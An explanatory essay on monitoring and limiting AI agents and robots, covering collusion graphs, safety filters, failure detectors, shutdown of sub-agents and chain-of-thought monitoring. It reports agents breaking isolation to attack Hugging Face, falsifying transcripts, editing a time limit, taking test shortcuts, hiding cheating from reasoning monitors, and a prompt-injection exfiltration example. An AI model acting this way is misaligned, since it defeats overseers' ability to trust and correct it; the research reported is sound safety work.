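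The graph does not show why the split happened. The agents in each triangle might be fixing prices, or trading the same goods in a circle to look busy, or their owners might simply have signed a joint contract. An investigator can use the monitor to decide which messages to read first. The monitor needs reliable identifiers to show when all the agents in a triangle belong to one company, which is probably harmless. Without them, an agent that its owner deletes and restarts under a new name would also look like a new participant.

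Watching the interactions in a large population of agents requires software. The 1.5 million agents on Moltbook could form about 1.1 trillion pairs, and although most pairs never interact, people could not check the rest by hand.

A graph of messages would have missed the German petrol stations, because their programs responded to public prices and didn't need to send one another messages. To catch them, a monitor would have to link two stations in the graph when one's price cuts regularly follow the other's, and then rule out common causes such as a change in the oil price. Reid and colleagues warn that agents that do exchange messages might hide signals in ordinary-looking ones or drift into a shorthand that people can't read. The graph would still show that these agents were in contact, but reading their messages would not explain what they were doing.

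### General ability from many lesser agents

*Distributional AGI Safety*, a 2025 paper by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, addresses a less familiar risk than price-fixing. Its "patchwork AGI hypothesis" is that artificial general intelligence (AGI) may first appear in a network of more limited agents that pass work to one another. The paper defines AGI as an AI system that can perform any task that people routinely perform. Most safety research assumes instead that one company will build AGI as a single system and can test it before release.

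The paper illustrates the idea with a financial report. One agent divides up the task, a second searches for news and company filings, a third extracts the figures from the filings, and a fourth writes code to analyse the trend. None of them could have produced the report alone. Businesses have reason to build such networks because a cheap specialist is often good enough, and shared protocols such as MCP and A2A make it easier for agents to use one another's skills. A better program for dividing up tasks could suddenly raise the whole network's ability. Since no company would have designed the resulting system, none would have tested it, and people might not recognise it for some time.

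The hypothesis has become somewhat less plausible since December 2025, when Tomašev and colleagues could still note that most models failed at software tasks that take a person more than three hours. Agents now often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so one system can do more of the work that they expected a group to share. General ability may therefore appear in a single model first. Tomašev and colleagues argue that their safeguards would matter in that case too, because generally capable agents would still interact with each other.

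They would detect a patchwork by looking for groups that routinely solve problems none of their members can solve alone, and by searching the interaction graph for clusters that stay together and exchange unusually large amounts of data. The triangles in the example above are a small version of that pattern. The paper does not test whether such clusters accompany a jump in ability, and an ordinary business partnership could also produce such a cluster.

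### Markets built for monitoring

Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a group of agents may be easier to govern than one very capable model, because the model's computation is hard to interpret, while agents interact through channels that people can design. They propose that agents interact in controlled markets with four layers of protection: the rules of the market, minimum safety standards for each agent, live monitoring, and external law and insurance.

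If the pharmacy in the wrong-medicine example belonged to such a market, the shopping agent would need a registered identifier and an append-only log, as in the designs for shared audit records. It would also deposit a bond before accepting a high-risk task, and would lose the bond if an independent AI overseer found that it had acted maliciously or negligently. Its record would determine its reputation, and a serious breach of trust would quickly get it excluded. Trained human overseers, independent of the companies, could investigate and intervene. If the monitor detected a dangerous surge in activity, the market could slow down or pause automatically.

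The rules also have to make safe behaviour profitable. An agent that runs careful checks costs more and answers more slowly, so careless competitors could drive it out of the market. Tomašev and colleagues hope buyers would pay extra for certified agents. They would also charge agents for the burdens those agents impose on others. For example, an agent that fills a shared database with near-copies of existing entries makes everyone else's searches slower and less accurate, so it would pay a higher fee for each addition.

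It is hard to decide how separate such a market should be from the rest of the economy. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) classifies these markets by whether someone designed them and by how easily things pass in and out, and suggests that high-risk sectors may need to test agents in a sealed market first. But agents in a sealed market can't do work outside it, such as delivering medicine. Every opening that makes the market useful also allows harm to spread beyond it, and Tomašev and colleagues doubt that people could check everything that passes through a busy one.

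Agents may also learn to stay just below any threshold they can detect, for example by spacing out their transactions. The paper therefore recommends keeping the monitor's triggers secret and changing them, as financial auditors do. This makes it harder for companies to contest a false alarm, because they can't know which rule their agent triggered. A central monitor that can exclude agents is also an attractive target, and the paper warns that powerful people, or a patchwork AGI, could disable it or use it against others.

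Many of these measures do not yet exist, but stock markets offer a partial precedent. When US share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes in May 2010, regulators took almost five months to publish their full account, partly because the records were scattered among exchanges and brokers. Regulators later ordered the industry to build the Consolidated Audit Trail, which links orders across the country's markets. Firms have until the next morning to report, so even this system is better suited to investigation than to live intervention.

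### A simple controller in reserve

A robot can cause harm faster than a person can react, and the traffic to watch includes the commands that pass from its model to its motors. Engineers have an established way to guard that connection, called runtime assurance:

1. A complex controller, such as a learned model, proposes a movement.
2. A monitor predicts where the movement would take the machine and compares the result with a fixed safety limit.
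3. If the machine would breach the limit, a simple backup controller takes over and, for example, brakes.
4. The complex controller resumes once the machine is safely within the limit.

The monitor has to act while the backup can still succeed. For example, a delivery robot might move at 1.5 metres per second, need 0.2 seconds to start braking, and then slow by 1.5 metres per second every second. It would travel 0.3 metres before the brakes engage and another 0.75 metres while braking. The backup must therefore take over when a person standing ahead is still at least 1.05 metres away, plus a margin for measurement error.

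The main advantage is that engineers only have to verify the monitor and the backup, which are small enough to test thoroughly and sometimes to prove correct. They don't have to understand the learned model. The same principle already works in aircraft, with a human pilot in place of the model. Since 2014, American F-16 fighters have carried a system that predicts collisions with the ground and pulls the aircraft up if the pilot does not, and the US Air Force credits it with saving several pilots.

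Runtime assurance needs a safe fallback, though. A delivery robot can usually stop, but stopping on a level crossing is dangerous, and a drone in the air can't just switch off. The monitor also depends on its sensors, so it won't brake for a person the sensors miss.

### Filters that adjust a movement

Taking over completely is disruptive if the robot only needs to move a little to one side. A safety filter instead changes the proposed movement as little as possible. Many filters use a control barrier function, *h*, which is positive while the robot is safe and zero at the limit. If the model proposes the command *u*₀, the filter chooses the command *u* that

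minimises ‖*u* − *u*₀‖² subject to d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α(*h*)

The condition restricts how fast the robot may approach the limit. Suppose *h* is the gripper's distance from a bottle minus a margin of 5 centimetres, and α(*h*) is 2*h* per second. At 15 centimetres from the bottle, *h* is 10 centimetres and the gripper may approach at up to 20 centimetres per second. At 7 centimetres, the maximum is 4 centimetres per second, and at 5 centimetres the gripper may not move any closer.

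Several teams have added such filters to robots driven by vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction directly into movements. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) proposes a filter guided by the model's own attention and describes two earlier filters, one that prevents collisions and another that enforces rules based on what an object is.

*LIBERO-Safety* (2026), a set of safety tests for these models, includes a trial on a real robot arm. The arm knocked over a bottle when it followed its planned path without a filter, but with the filter it went around the bottle and completed its task. One demonstration with one kind of obstacle does not establish a success rate. The standard filter also includes a term that permits small breaches but penalizes them. This keeps the robot from freezing when no command meets the condition, but it weakens the guarantee.

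### Noticing that a robot is failing

A robot can avoid every obstacle and still fail at its task. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) distinguishes erratic failures, in which the robot's planned movements keep changing, from failures in which it moves steadily but makes no progress. To detect the latter, a second AI model has to judge the robot's progress from the camera images.

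*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that needs no examples of failure. The robots plan a short series of movements, carry out the first few, and then plan again, so successive plans overlap. The detector measures how much the plans differ where they overlap, and how far the model's internal values are from those its training data produces. It raises an alarm if either measure exceeds its threshold.

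They tested it on six tasks with real robot arms, using two models and about 80 runs for each. The table gives results for three of the tasks. The scores combine the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that were correct, over all possible thresholds, and 1.00 is perfect:

| Task | X-VLA (smaller model) | π0.5 (larger model) |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Drawer | 0.91 | 0.68 |
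| Cups | 0.93 | 0.63 |

The same detector did worse with the larger model on all three tasks. Part of the difference may come from how often each model failed, because random guessing scores higher on this measure when failures are common. On Blocks, disagreement between plans alone scored 0.92 and 0.95, better than the combined detector. Adding a second detection method can catch more failures, but it also adds that method's errors.

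The detector adds very little computing time. The three methods it was compared with each needed 32 sample plans per step and were too slow for live use, so Seligmann and colleagues tested them on recordings. They also measured how early each alarm came, but combined this with accuracy in a single index that can't be converted to seconds.

*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, MIND, that also tries to identify the cause of a failure. MIND breaks the model's internal activity into many features and labels those that reliably match a fact about the robot, such as "gripper near the bowl" or "gripper about to close". If the second is active without the first, MIND can report that the robot is about to close its gripper too early. In simulation, it detected 99% of failures, with a median delay of ten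 steps, and raised false alarms in 3% of successful runs.

MIND did less well in a small number of runs on a real robot. Its false alarm rate rose to 13%. In random pairs of one failed and one successful run, it gave the failed run the higher score 84% of the time, compared with about 99% for the same model in simulation.

Delays are also hard to compare between studies, because studies define the start of a failure differently. *FailureSpot* (2026) uses the first moment the robot stops making meaningful progress. MIND's definition depends on when the robot last dropped the object, or when successful runs would have reached the next stage. The same alarm could therefore count as late in one study and early in another.

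False alarms would matter in a warehouse. Suppose an arm makes 1,000 picks a day and 20 of them fail. With MIND's rates from simulation, staff would get about 20 correct alarms and 29 false ones each day. With a false alarm rate of 13%, they would get about 127 false alarms. The laboratory runs covered only a few fixed tasks, so they do not show how the rates would change with new products, worn grippers or a dirty camera.

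None of these detectors is designed to detect when a robot picks up the wrong medicine. An arm that smoothly picks up a familiar-looking box of 10 mg tablets by mistake still has a consistent plan, keeps its distance from obstacles and makes good progress. To catch the mistake, a monitor would have to compare the box's label with the pharmacy's order, which came from another company's system.

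## The case for limiting what systems may do instead of supervising more

An alarm from a monitor usually goes to a person, who may have only seconds to decide what to do, little idea of what the system was doing, and no way to undo it. Sceptics argue that another dashboard or approval button would do little to help that person and would make them easier to blame afterwards. They would restrict what agents and robots can do, and loosen the restrictions only where supervision demonstrably works. Most still want people to supervise, but object to products whose safety depends on a supervisor who can't do the job.

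### What a supervisor would need

When OpenAI launched an agent in 2025, it told users "you're always in control", because the agent asked permission for important actions and users could interrupt it. Passi and Singh (2026) reply in *The Oversight Fallacy* that a pause button is useless to someone who can't tell what the agent has done or when to press it. Their study, which the research institute Data & Society published in July, draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. The laboratory tests whether coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex can do ordinary research tasks in a way scientists would accept.

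In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and off. It should have averaged each fly's speeds and then averaged across the flies. Instead, it used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted error and the agent passed. The lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong". The team found the shortcut only when it reviewed the agent's steps.

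Passi and Singh conclude that effective oversight has four components:

- **Knowledge** of what the system can do and how it tends to fail.
- **Observation** of its steps and assumptions as well as its output.
- **Control** over its tools, data and permitted actions.
- **Intervention** in time to pause, redirect or reverse its work.

Intervention depends on the other three, but companies mostly provide intervention, partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of what the agent did. In the warehouse example, a supervisor who had to approve every pick would see a request for shelf 14G and have no reason to suspect that the database listed 14C.

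They want builders and deployers to take on more of the responsibility. Builders should explain what each setting does and let users click on part of a result to see the steps behind it. Before adopting an agent, deployers should arrange access to logs and independent review. They should also decide who may halt the agent, withdraw its credentials or order a rerun, and give those people time and training.

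The fieldwork shows how a plausible result can hide a bad method, but not how often this happens. The lead researcher can quickly spot serious errors in the analysis by plotting the positions of a fly's left and right legs, which should alternate when it walks. But the plot can still look right when every label is off by one video frame, which can happen if an agent moves data between a programming language that counts from zero and one that counts from one.

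### Moral crumple zones

Passi and Singh warn that users without these four components become "moral crumple zones", a term the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish developed in a 2019 article of that name. It describes the person nearest to an automated system, who absorbs the blame and so protects the system and the organisations behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

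One of Elish's main cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, and without reliable readings the autopilot switched off. The pilots suddenly had to fly by hand, at night and at high altitude. One of them kept pulling the nose up until the wings lost lift, and the crew did not recognise the problem in time. Many accounts blamed the pilots, who did make mistakes, but Elish stresses that automation had left them little practice in flying by hand and then returned control to them when flying was hardest.

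In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was looking at her phone. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause, but also criticised Uber for doing too little about the complacency that sets in when people watch a car that nearly always drives itself. Although the driver was at fault, few people could do her job well for long.

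### Supervision that wears down the supervisor

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that overseeing agents erodes the judgement that oversight requires. It builds on a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who noted that operators of automated plants lose the skills they need to take over when the automation fails. A programmer who mostly approves an agent's code gets less practice at writing code, and so becomes worse at spotting the agent's mistakes.

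The position paper also describes a possible feedback loop. A tired reviewer approves a plan because it reads well. The company counts the approval as a success and uses it to train the agent, which learns to write confident summaries that are easy to skim. Reviewers then read even less closely. The paper does not test whether this loop occurs in practice. A later section covers measurements of reviewers' attention.

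Mitchell and colleagues dispute the argument that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for people to judge, while an agent acts and asks them to authorise steps in a plan that keeps changing. They propose many aids for reviewers, including breaks and regular practice without AI. They would also specify which actions an agent may take without approval, so that people can focus on decisions that need their attention. They think limits on agents make supervision more feasible but do not replace it.

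### Many narrow agents

A more radical proposal is to build systems out of agents that each have limited abilities. In *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*, Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues call an agent bounded if limits on its information, design, resources or permitted actions keep it from fully achieving some set of goals. A calculator, for example, is nearly perfect at arithmetic but can't prove a theorem. The paper proposes combining such specialists through interfaces that specify what each may receive, return and do.

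One example is an office assistant that can read private files, read untrusted web pages and send messages outside the company. A malicious page can contain instructions to send out the files, and the assistant might follow them. Designers can divide these powers among several agents, but if the agents exchange free text, the web reader can pass the instructions to the file reader, which can pass the files to the agent that sends messages. The division works only if the interfaces between the agents block this, for example by letting the web reader return just a date and a price.

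Hyland and colleagues add that the orchestrator, the agent that assigns the work, needs limits too, or it becomes the all-powerful system they want to avoid. They accept that their approach gives less general ability for the same computing power, and do not claim it is better for every task.

The approach is in tension with Tomašev and colleagues' patchwork hypothesis that a network of limited agents becomes generally capable without anyone planning it. Hyland and colleagues want groups to achieve more than their members can, so limiting each agent does not by itself limit the group.

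### Limits on software agents

Reid and colleagues describe several controls that can work without anyone watching each action. The simplest is a list of permitted actions, with software outside the model blocking everything else. This is safer than a list of forbidden actions, which misses anything its author forgot to include. Researchers at the security firm Zenity planted an instruction that made an agent open a new chat connection and accept messages from an attacker's bot. A list of approved connections would have blocked that connection.

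Caps limit how much an agent can spend and how many agents can run at once. They have to apply to the whole group. If every agent may start *b* others, and this continues for *d* generations, the total is

1 + *b* + *b*² + … + *b*ᵈ

If one agent creates five others, and each new agent does the same, there are 781 agents after four generations, including the first. If each may spend £20, together they can spend £15,620. A shared budget prevents this, provided the software reserves the money before each purchase. Otherwise, two agents could both see that £20 is left and both spend it.

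Shutdown also has to cover the group, because an agent's sub-agents may keep running after it stops. Reid and colleagues want an agent that receives a shutdown signal to pass it on to those it started. An agent that has crashed can't do this, so a more robust version would let the platform keep the list of who started whom:

1. The platform stops the agent and all its descendants from starting new agents.
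2. It orders each of them to stop.
3. It withdraws the credentials of any that do not confirm, and alerts a person.

Without the first step, a sub-agent could start another one just before it stopped. The backup is expiry, which gives each running copy a fixed lifetime, perhaps ten minutes. The copy ends unless the platform renews it, so a forgotten copy still stops. Neither method can stop another company's systems. The pharmacy in the wrong-medicine example could stop its own agent and cancel the order, but only the warehouse company could stop the robot.

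A clearance period delays the moment when a transaction becomes binding. Reid and colleagues imagine a company that authorises its purchasing agent to spend $20,000 when it meant $10,000. The company corrects the limit while the agent is still negotiating, but the agent checked its authority only at the start and agrees to a price above the new limit. With a clearance period, the company could still cancel. The period only helps if a person or program checks the deal before the period ends, and it must come before any step that nobody can reverse. For example, a pharmacy that holds orders for ten minutes must do so before anyone swallows a tablet.

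Circuit breakers slow or stop activity when a measurement crosses a threshold. Suppose thousands of shopping agents switch to the cheapest energy supplier, which then raises its price, so they all switch again. A marketplace could first limit how many customers may switch per hour, then pause switching altogether. Like Tomašev and colleagues, Reid and colleagues would keep some triggers secret. If a trigger is public, investors may rush to sell before it halts trading. Critics believed this happened in China's stock markets in January 2016, after a new rule halted trading for 15 minutes if a share index fell by 5%, and for the rest of the day if it fell by 7%. The rule closed the markets early on two of its first four days, and regulators suspended it.

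### Where a machine may operate and how hard it may push

A driverless car's equivalent of a permitted-action list is its operational design domain, the set of conditions, such as roads, speeds, weather and times of day, in which its designers intend it to drive. In June 2022, California allowed Cruise to charge for driverless rides in parts of San Francisco, but only between 10 pm and 6 am, at up to 30 miles per hour, and not in heavy rain or fog. The car has to recognise when it is about to leave its domain, so its sensors must detect fog as well as other cars. A car can still drive badly within its domain, as Waymo's cars did when they passed stopped school buses on streets where the company was allowed to operate.

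Robots that work beside people often have limits on speed and force. A specification from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) lists how much force different parts of the body can take. To convert a force limit into a speed limit, engineers treat the body part as a spring:

*v* = *F* / √(*μk*)

Here *F* is the maximum force, *k* the stiffness of the body part, and *μ* a mass that combines the robot's moving parts with the body part they hit. For a brief blow to the chest, typical values might be 280 newtons, 25,000 newtons per metre and 8 kilograms, which give a maximum speed of about 0.63 metres per second. A separate controller can enforce this limit whatever speed the learned model outputs. The calculation assumes blunt contact, and a robot holding a knife can injure someone at a much lower speed and force.

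### When stopping is dangerous

If a machine leaves its domain or develops a fault, it should reach a minimal-risk condition, a stable state in which harm is least likely. Under UN Regulation 157, a car that asks its driver to take over must in most situations wait at least ten seconds for a response. If none comes, it must slow down gently and stop with its hazard lights on. This procedure is less drastic than the emergency takeover in runtime assurance. A driverless taxi has no driver to ask, so it usually tries to pull over.

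The best state depends on the machine and the situation:

| Machine | Usual minimal-risk state | When that state is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxi | Stopped at the roadside | Someone is under the car, or a fire engine needs to pass |
| Robot arm | Joints locked by brakes | The arm has trapped someone's hand |
| Delivery drone | Landed | The drone is above a motorway |
| Powered exoskeleton | Holding its position | The wearer has fallen and can't get up |

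The Cruise car that dragged a woman in 2023 did so while moving to reach a minimal-risk condition. It would have done less harm if it had stayed where it first stopped. Stopping can also cause harm when many cars do it at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymo cars stopped at junctions where the traffic lights had failed. Each stop may have been cautious, but together they blocked streets and worsened the congestion.

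Software agents have the same problem. An agent that stops halfway through moving customer records can leave two incomplete databases. Reid and colleagues recommend checkpoints, which are saved states an operator can return to. A checkpoint can restore the databases but can't recall an email the agent has already sent.

### Microsoft's draft code

In September 2026, Microsoft proposed to train some limits into its models. The company invited public comment on a draft, Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* (2026). Its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, described the draft as a constitution of sorts for future models, according to Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026). The 37-page draft is meant to guide development from 2027, Revell reports in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (2026).

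Microsoft's draft AI code of conduct ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, September 2026). Under the draft, models must accept shutdown and must fail a task rather than work around the rules to complete it. This fits Microsoft AI's earlier *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, which favours systems that tend to specialise in one field over an unlimited entity with a high degree of autonomy.

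Microsoft's rule about failing a task addresses a real problem. Passi and Singh describe a test of The AI Scientist, a research agent from the company Sakana AI. When its experiments exceeded their time limit, it tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. A model trained on Microsoft's rule should report failure instead, but this would have to be tested, and Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training when it was published. A timer that the agent had no permission to edit would have enforced the limit whatever the model had learned. However, such restrictions protect only against the failures their designers foresaw, so restrictions and training complement each other.

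### What the limits cost

Limits make systems less useful. An agent that can only answer questions from a product catalogue can't do much harm, but it also can't sort out an unusual complaint. A company may also gain nothing by restraining only its own agents if they share a resource with other companies' agents, because the others can use whatever its agents leave. Limits on the use of shared resources therefore have to come from a marketplace or a regulator that can impose them on everyone.

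Somebody also has to check the limits. Nobody noticed for months that Anthropic's security tests were connected to the internet. Checking each permission separately is not enough, because harmless permissions can be dangerous in combination, as with the office assistant. Testers have to try to break out, and try again whenever the agent gets a new tool. This still takes supervision, but a company can do much of it before the agent starts work.

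General-purpose agents are the hardest case for conventional risk assessment, which begins with a list of what a system will do. Nobody can write that list for an agent meant to handle whatever comes up. Reid and colleagues report that many such agents never get beyond the experimental stage because assessors won't approve behaviour they can't describe. Writing more detailed instructions has drawbacks too. In the biology laboratory, the agent did slightly better in a small experiment when scientists spelled out the method, but the run cost more, and the scientists had already done some of the thinking they wanted to delegate.

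Supporters of limits can answer that setting a limit doesn't require predicting everything an agent will do. A spending cap works whether the agent buys medicine or train tickets, and a force limit works whatever the robot is trying to pick up. Such general limits reduce the damage from a mistake but often can't prevent it. For example, neither limit would stop a system from buying or picking up the wrong box of tablets, which costs and weighs about as much as the right one.

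Reid and colleagues suggest two ways to give general-purpose agents more freedom. Assessors could approve each plan instead of the agent as a whole, which would bring back the approval queue that sceptics distrust. Or a company could treat the agent like an apprentice and widen its permissions as it proves reliable, although the agent, unlike an apprentice, can't be held accountable for its mistakes. Regulators already widen permissions in a similar way for driverless cars, but a good record in a narrow domain may not carry over to a wider one. In August 2023, California allowed Cruise to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour, and less than two months later one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in an accident.

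## Do the records show why a system acted?

Whether a system with a good safety record will also be safe in a new setting depends partly on why it behaved well in the old one, and records seldom establish that. In the warehouse example, the trace shows that the order agent received shelf 14C and passed on 14G, but not why. The agent may have confused two orders, or it may have relied on an old note that the product was on 14G. These causes need different repairs, and the fault will recur if an engineer fixes the wrong one.

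All five views depend on records. Even people who prefer limits to supervision need them to decide when to loosen a limit.

### What a record of events can settle

Many questions need no account of reasons:

| Question | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Which model acted, and on whose instructions? | Identifiers, stored prompts |
| What happened in what order? | Times and parent links in the trace |
| Did the agent have permission? | The grants in force at that moment |
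| What did the robot's sensors register, and how did it move? | The data recorder |
| Did anyone have time to step in? | The times of the alarm and the action |

An insurer or a court may need little more than a trace showing where the error occurred. If the error was inside the warehouse company's system, the pharmacy knows whom to ask for compensation, regardless of what happened inside the order agent. But the trace gives little idea whether the agent would repeat the mistake with another product.

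The inquiry into the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face needed both kinds of evidence. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) set out to answer seven questions. Prompts, messages and actions could largely show which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and how they worked together. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

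One of the seven questions was about the agents' reasoning. To answer it, METR had about 1,300 transcripts containing the text the models wrote while working. METR used AI programs to label the motives in the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The programs labeled 97 agents as seeking information about the program that would score their test, 89 as seeking solutions or other agents' transcripts, and 21 as trying to help other agents. Many agents also wrote that the attack was outside their task. Without this text, investigators would have had to guess whether the agents had mistaken Hugging Face for part of the test.

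METR did not have time to check the labels carefully. It found that agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts, though the cases it found were small experiments and easy to spot. A motive an agent wrote down may also not be the one that drove its actions.

A model's training can also help explain why it acted. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour. Investigators cannot determine that from any trace of the incident, and METR acknowledges that a full inquiry could take months.

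### Testing the reasoning text with a planted hint

Many language models write out a chain of thought before they answer or act. Researchers call this text faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer. They cannot read that computation directly, so they plant a hint:

1. They ask a model the same multiple-choice question many times and count how often it picks, say, answer B.
2. They add a hint that favours B, such as a remark that a professor thinks B is right, and ask again.
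3. If B becomes more common, the hint had an effect.
4. They count how many of the B answers come with reasoning text that mentions the hint's influence.

Suppose the model picks B 20% of the time without the hint and 80% with it. At least (80 − 20) / 80, or 75%, of the B answers then depend on the hint. If only 30% of the texts mention its influence, the text falls well short. In general, if *p*₀ and *p*₁ are the shares of B answers without and with the hint, and *m* is the share of those texts that mention its influence,

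*R* = (*p*₁ − *p*₀) / *p*₁, and the score is *m* / *R*, capped at 1.

The score here is 0.3 / 0.75 = 0.4, calculated over many answers. The test does not identify which B answers depended on the hint, so an investigator with a single trace would have to run the model again to apply it.

In early tests, models' explanations usually left out what had influenced their answers. In 2023 Turpin and colleagues biased models' prompts, for instance by including examples in which the right answer was always "A". Accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of reasoning tasks, and the models' explanations almost never mentioned the bias. In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found that when Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint only 25% of the time. DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. Developers have since replaced both models.

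Defenders of reasoning text reasonably replied that many of these questions were easy enough to answer without writing anything, so the text might only justify an answer the model had already reached. If a model needs to write to solve a problem, its text should reveal more. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) tested this with hard classification tasks. It counted the text as necessary only if the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the answer without it.

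The omissions persisted in a task about diagnosing thyroid disease. Among the correct answers that needed reasoning text, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% and another clinical attribute influenced at least 24%, but the text almost never mentioned either influence. Bürger and colleagues suggest that a model may need to write out the conversion of laboratory values into familiar units to reach a diagnosis, but then take the patient's age into account in a single step without writing anything about it.

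The experiments used harmless tasks and four models from the Qwen 3 and Gemma 4 families, so the percentages may not hold for the strongest models. Bürger and colleagues also expect text to become reliable when a model has to work through the factor itself over many steps. Monitors caught nearly everything in earlier experiments, which fits this expectation. An agent that plans a long break-in will therefore probably leave evidence in its text, while one that slightly favours a supplier may not.

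### The newest models need to write less

A planted hint detects only one way in which text can mislead. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, match three failures with three tests:

| Failure | Test |
|---|---|
| The text justifies an answer the model already had | Plant a hint and see whether the text mentions it |
| Writing helps the model compute, but the words do not describe the computation | Alter or remove parts of the text and see whether the answer changes |
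| The exact wording matters beyond its plain meaning | Reword the text and see whether the model does worse |

Faithfulness is one of five conditions they set for relying on the model's written reasoning. The other four are that the model needs written reasoning for complex work, people can read it, a monitor catches harmful behaviour in it, and that monitor does better than one that sees only actions.

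Several of these conditions weakened in 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that a monitor can learn substantially less from Astra's reasoning text than from that of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The company compared the two using planted changes and other tests. A monitor that read only the reasoning text did worse with Astra for most text lengths, mainly because Astra wrote shorter texts that left out evidence, and sometimes wrote nothing.

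The gap narrowed when the two models' texts were equally long, but didn't always close. In some health questions, the researchers added the patient's opinion to the prompt. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but Astra's reasoning text gave what looked like an independent rationale. However, Astra's final answers cited the opinion more often than Sol's did, so a monitor that saw only the output performed better. An investigator should compare the reasoning with the answer rather than assume the reasoning is more reliable.

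The UK AI Security Institute measured how well Astra solves competition mathematics problems without reasoning in text. Astra solved half of the problems that take a person about 31 minutes. Sol reached the same success rate on problems that take a person under four minutes. Some of the problems may have been in Astra's training data, which would inflate its result.

Astra can also follow users' instructions about the style or content of its reasoning text. It complied in 60.9% of texts between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. In one test, a user asked who was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told the model not to reason about the question. Astra's reasoning text described sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, and its answer was correct. A trace of that run would contain reasoning text unrelated to the answer.

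Astra's ability to do this is not evidence that it does so unprompted. OpenAI found Astra more likely than Sol to respect security and safety restrictions, and released it partly for that reason. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) concludes that the results make it more important to develop ways to audit a model using more than its reasoning text.

Other companies report milder versions of the problem. Davies and Bearman report that Google DeepMind calls Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than the company's earlier models but still legible, and that Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.1 had slightly more control over its reasoning text than Claude Mythos Preview. Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI do not publish measurements for all five conditions, and their methods differ too much to rank them fairly.

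A customer may have no reasoning text at all. Developers usually supply a summary instead of the raw text, partly because competitors could train their own models on the raw text. When the UK institute tested Astra on long simulated cybersecurity tasks, up to 80% of the summaries were missing. A pharmacy that builds its agent on another company's model could therefore keep a perfect log and still have no stated reason for what the agent did.

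### Why training against a monitor can backfire

If a monitor finds an intention to cheat in the reasoning text, it seems natural to train the model not to write such things. The trouble is that training strengthens whatever earns the most reward. Suppose a coding model gets one point for passing a test and loses one if a monitor finds an intention to cheat. The model can solve the problem honestly in 30% of attempts and can always pass by cheating:

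| Behaviour | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Solves the problem honestly | 0.3 |
| Cheats and writes about it | 0 |
| Cheats without writing about it | 1 |

Penalising a model for suspicious reasoning removes the reward for cheating openly, but the model still gets the most reward by cheating without revealing it in its reasoning. Researchers at OpenAI observed this in 2025, when a model trained with such a penalty continued to cheat in many cases but its text no longer showed signs the monitor could detect. Davies and Bearman therefore count this kind of training among the threats to monitoring.

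Developers can leave the reasoning text out of the scoring, but that may not be enough. OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on Astra's reasoning text, yet the model's control over the text grew during training. The company is still looking for the cause. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) instead makes informative reasoning an explicit goal of training, but a model trained this way might learn to write what the monitor looks for, whether or not that text describes its computation.

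### Messages between agents

Agents' messages to one another can be hard to understand even when the log contains all of them. The agents that attacked Hugging Face wrote their messages as the names of folders in a shared software store. They ran words together in capitals and began each name with "zz", probably to put it at the top of the list. METR's investigators mistook "PHASEONE" for a stage of a project and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name. They never worked out what some phrases meant.

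Other agents often seemed to understand such messages immediately. METR suggests that they shared a context, since many were copies of the same model working on similar tasks. The terse style also suited the channel, so this case does not show that agents generally abandon plain language.

Small experiments show that private conventions can form and shift. In *From Signals to Structure* (2026), a language model played a game in which a sender had to tell a receiver which of several objects it meant. The meanings of established signals drifted during play, and accuracy fell late in the game. The study used one model, GPT-5.4 mini, and ran most conditions only once. *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that models could develop their own variants of language, possibly more efficient than ordinary language, when researchers explicitly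 asked for them. Neither result shows how often drift occurs among agents doing routine business.

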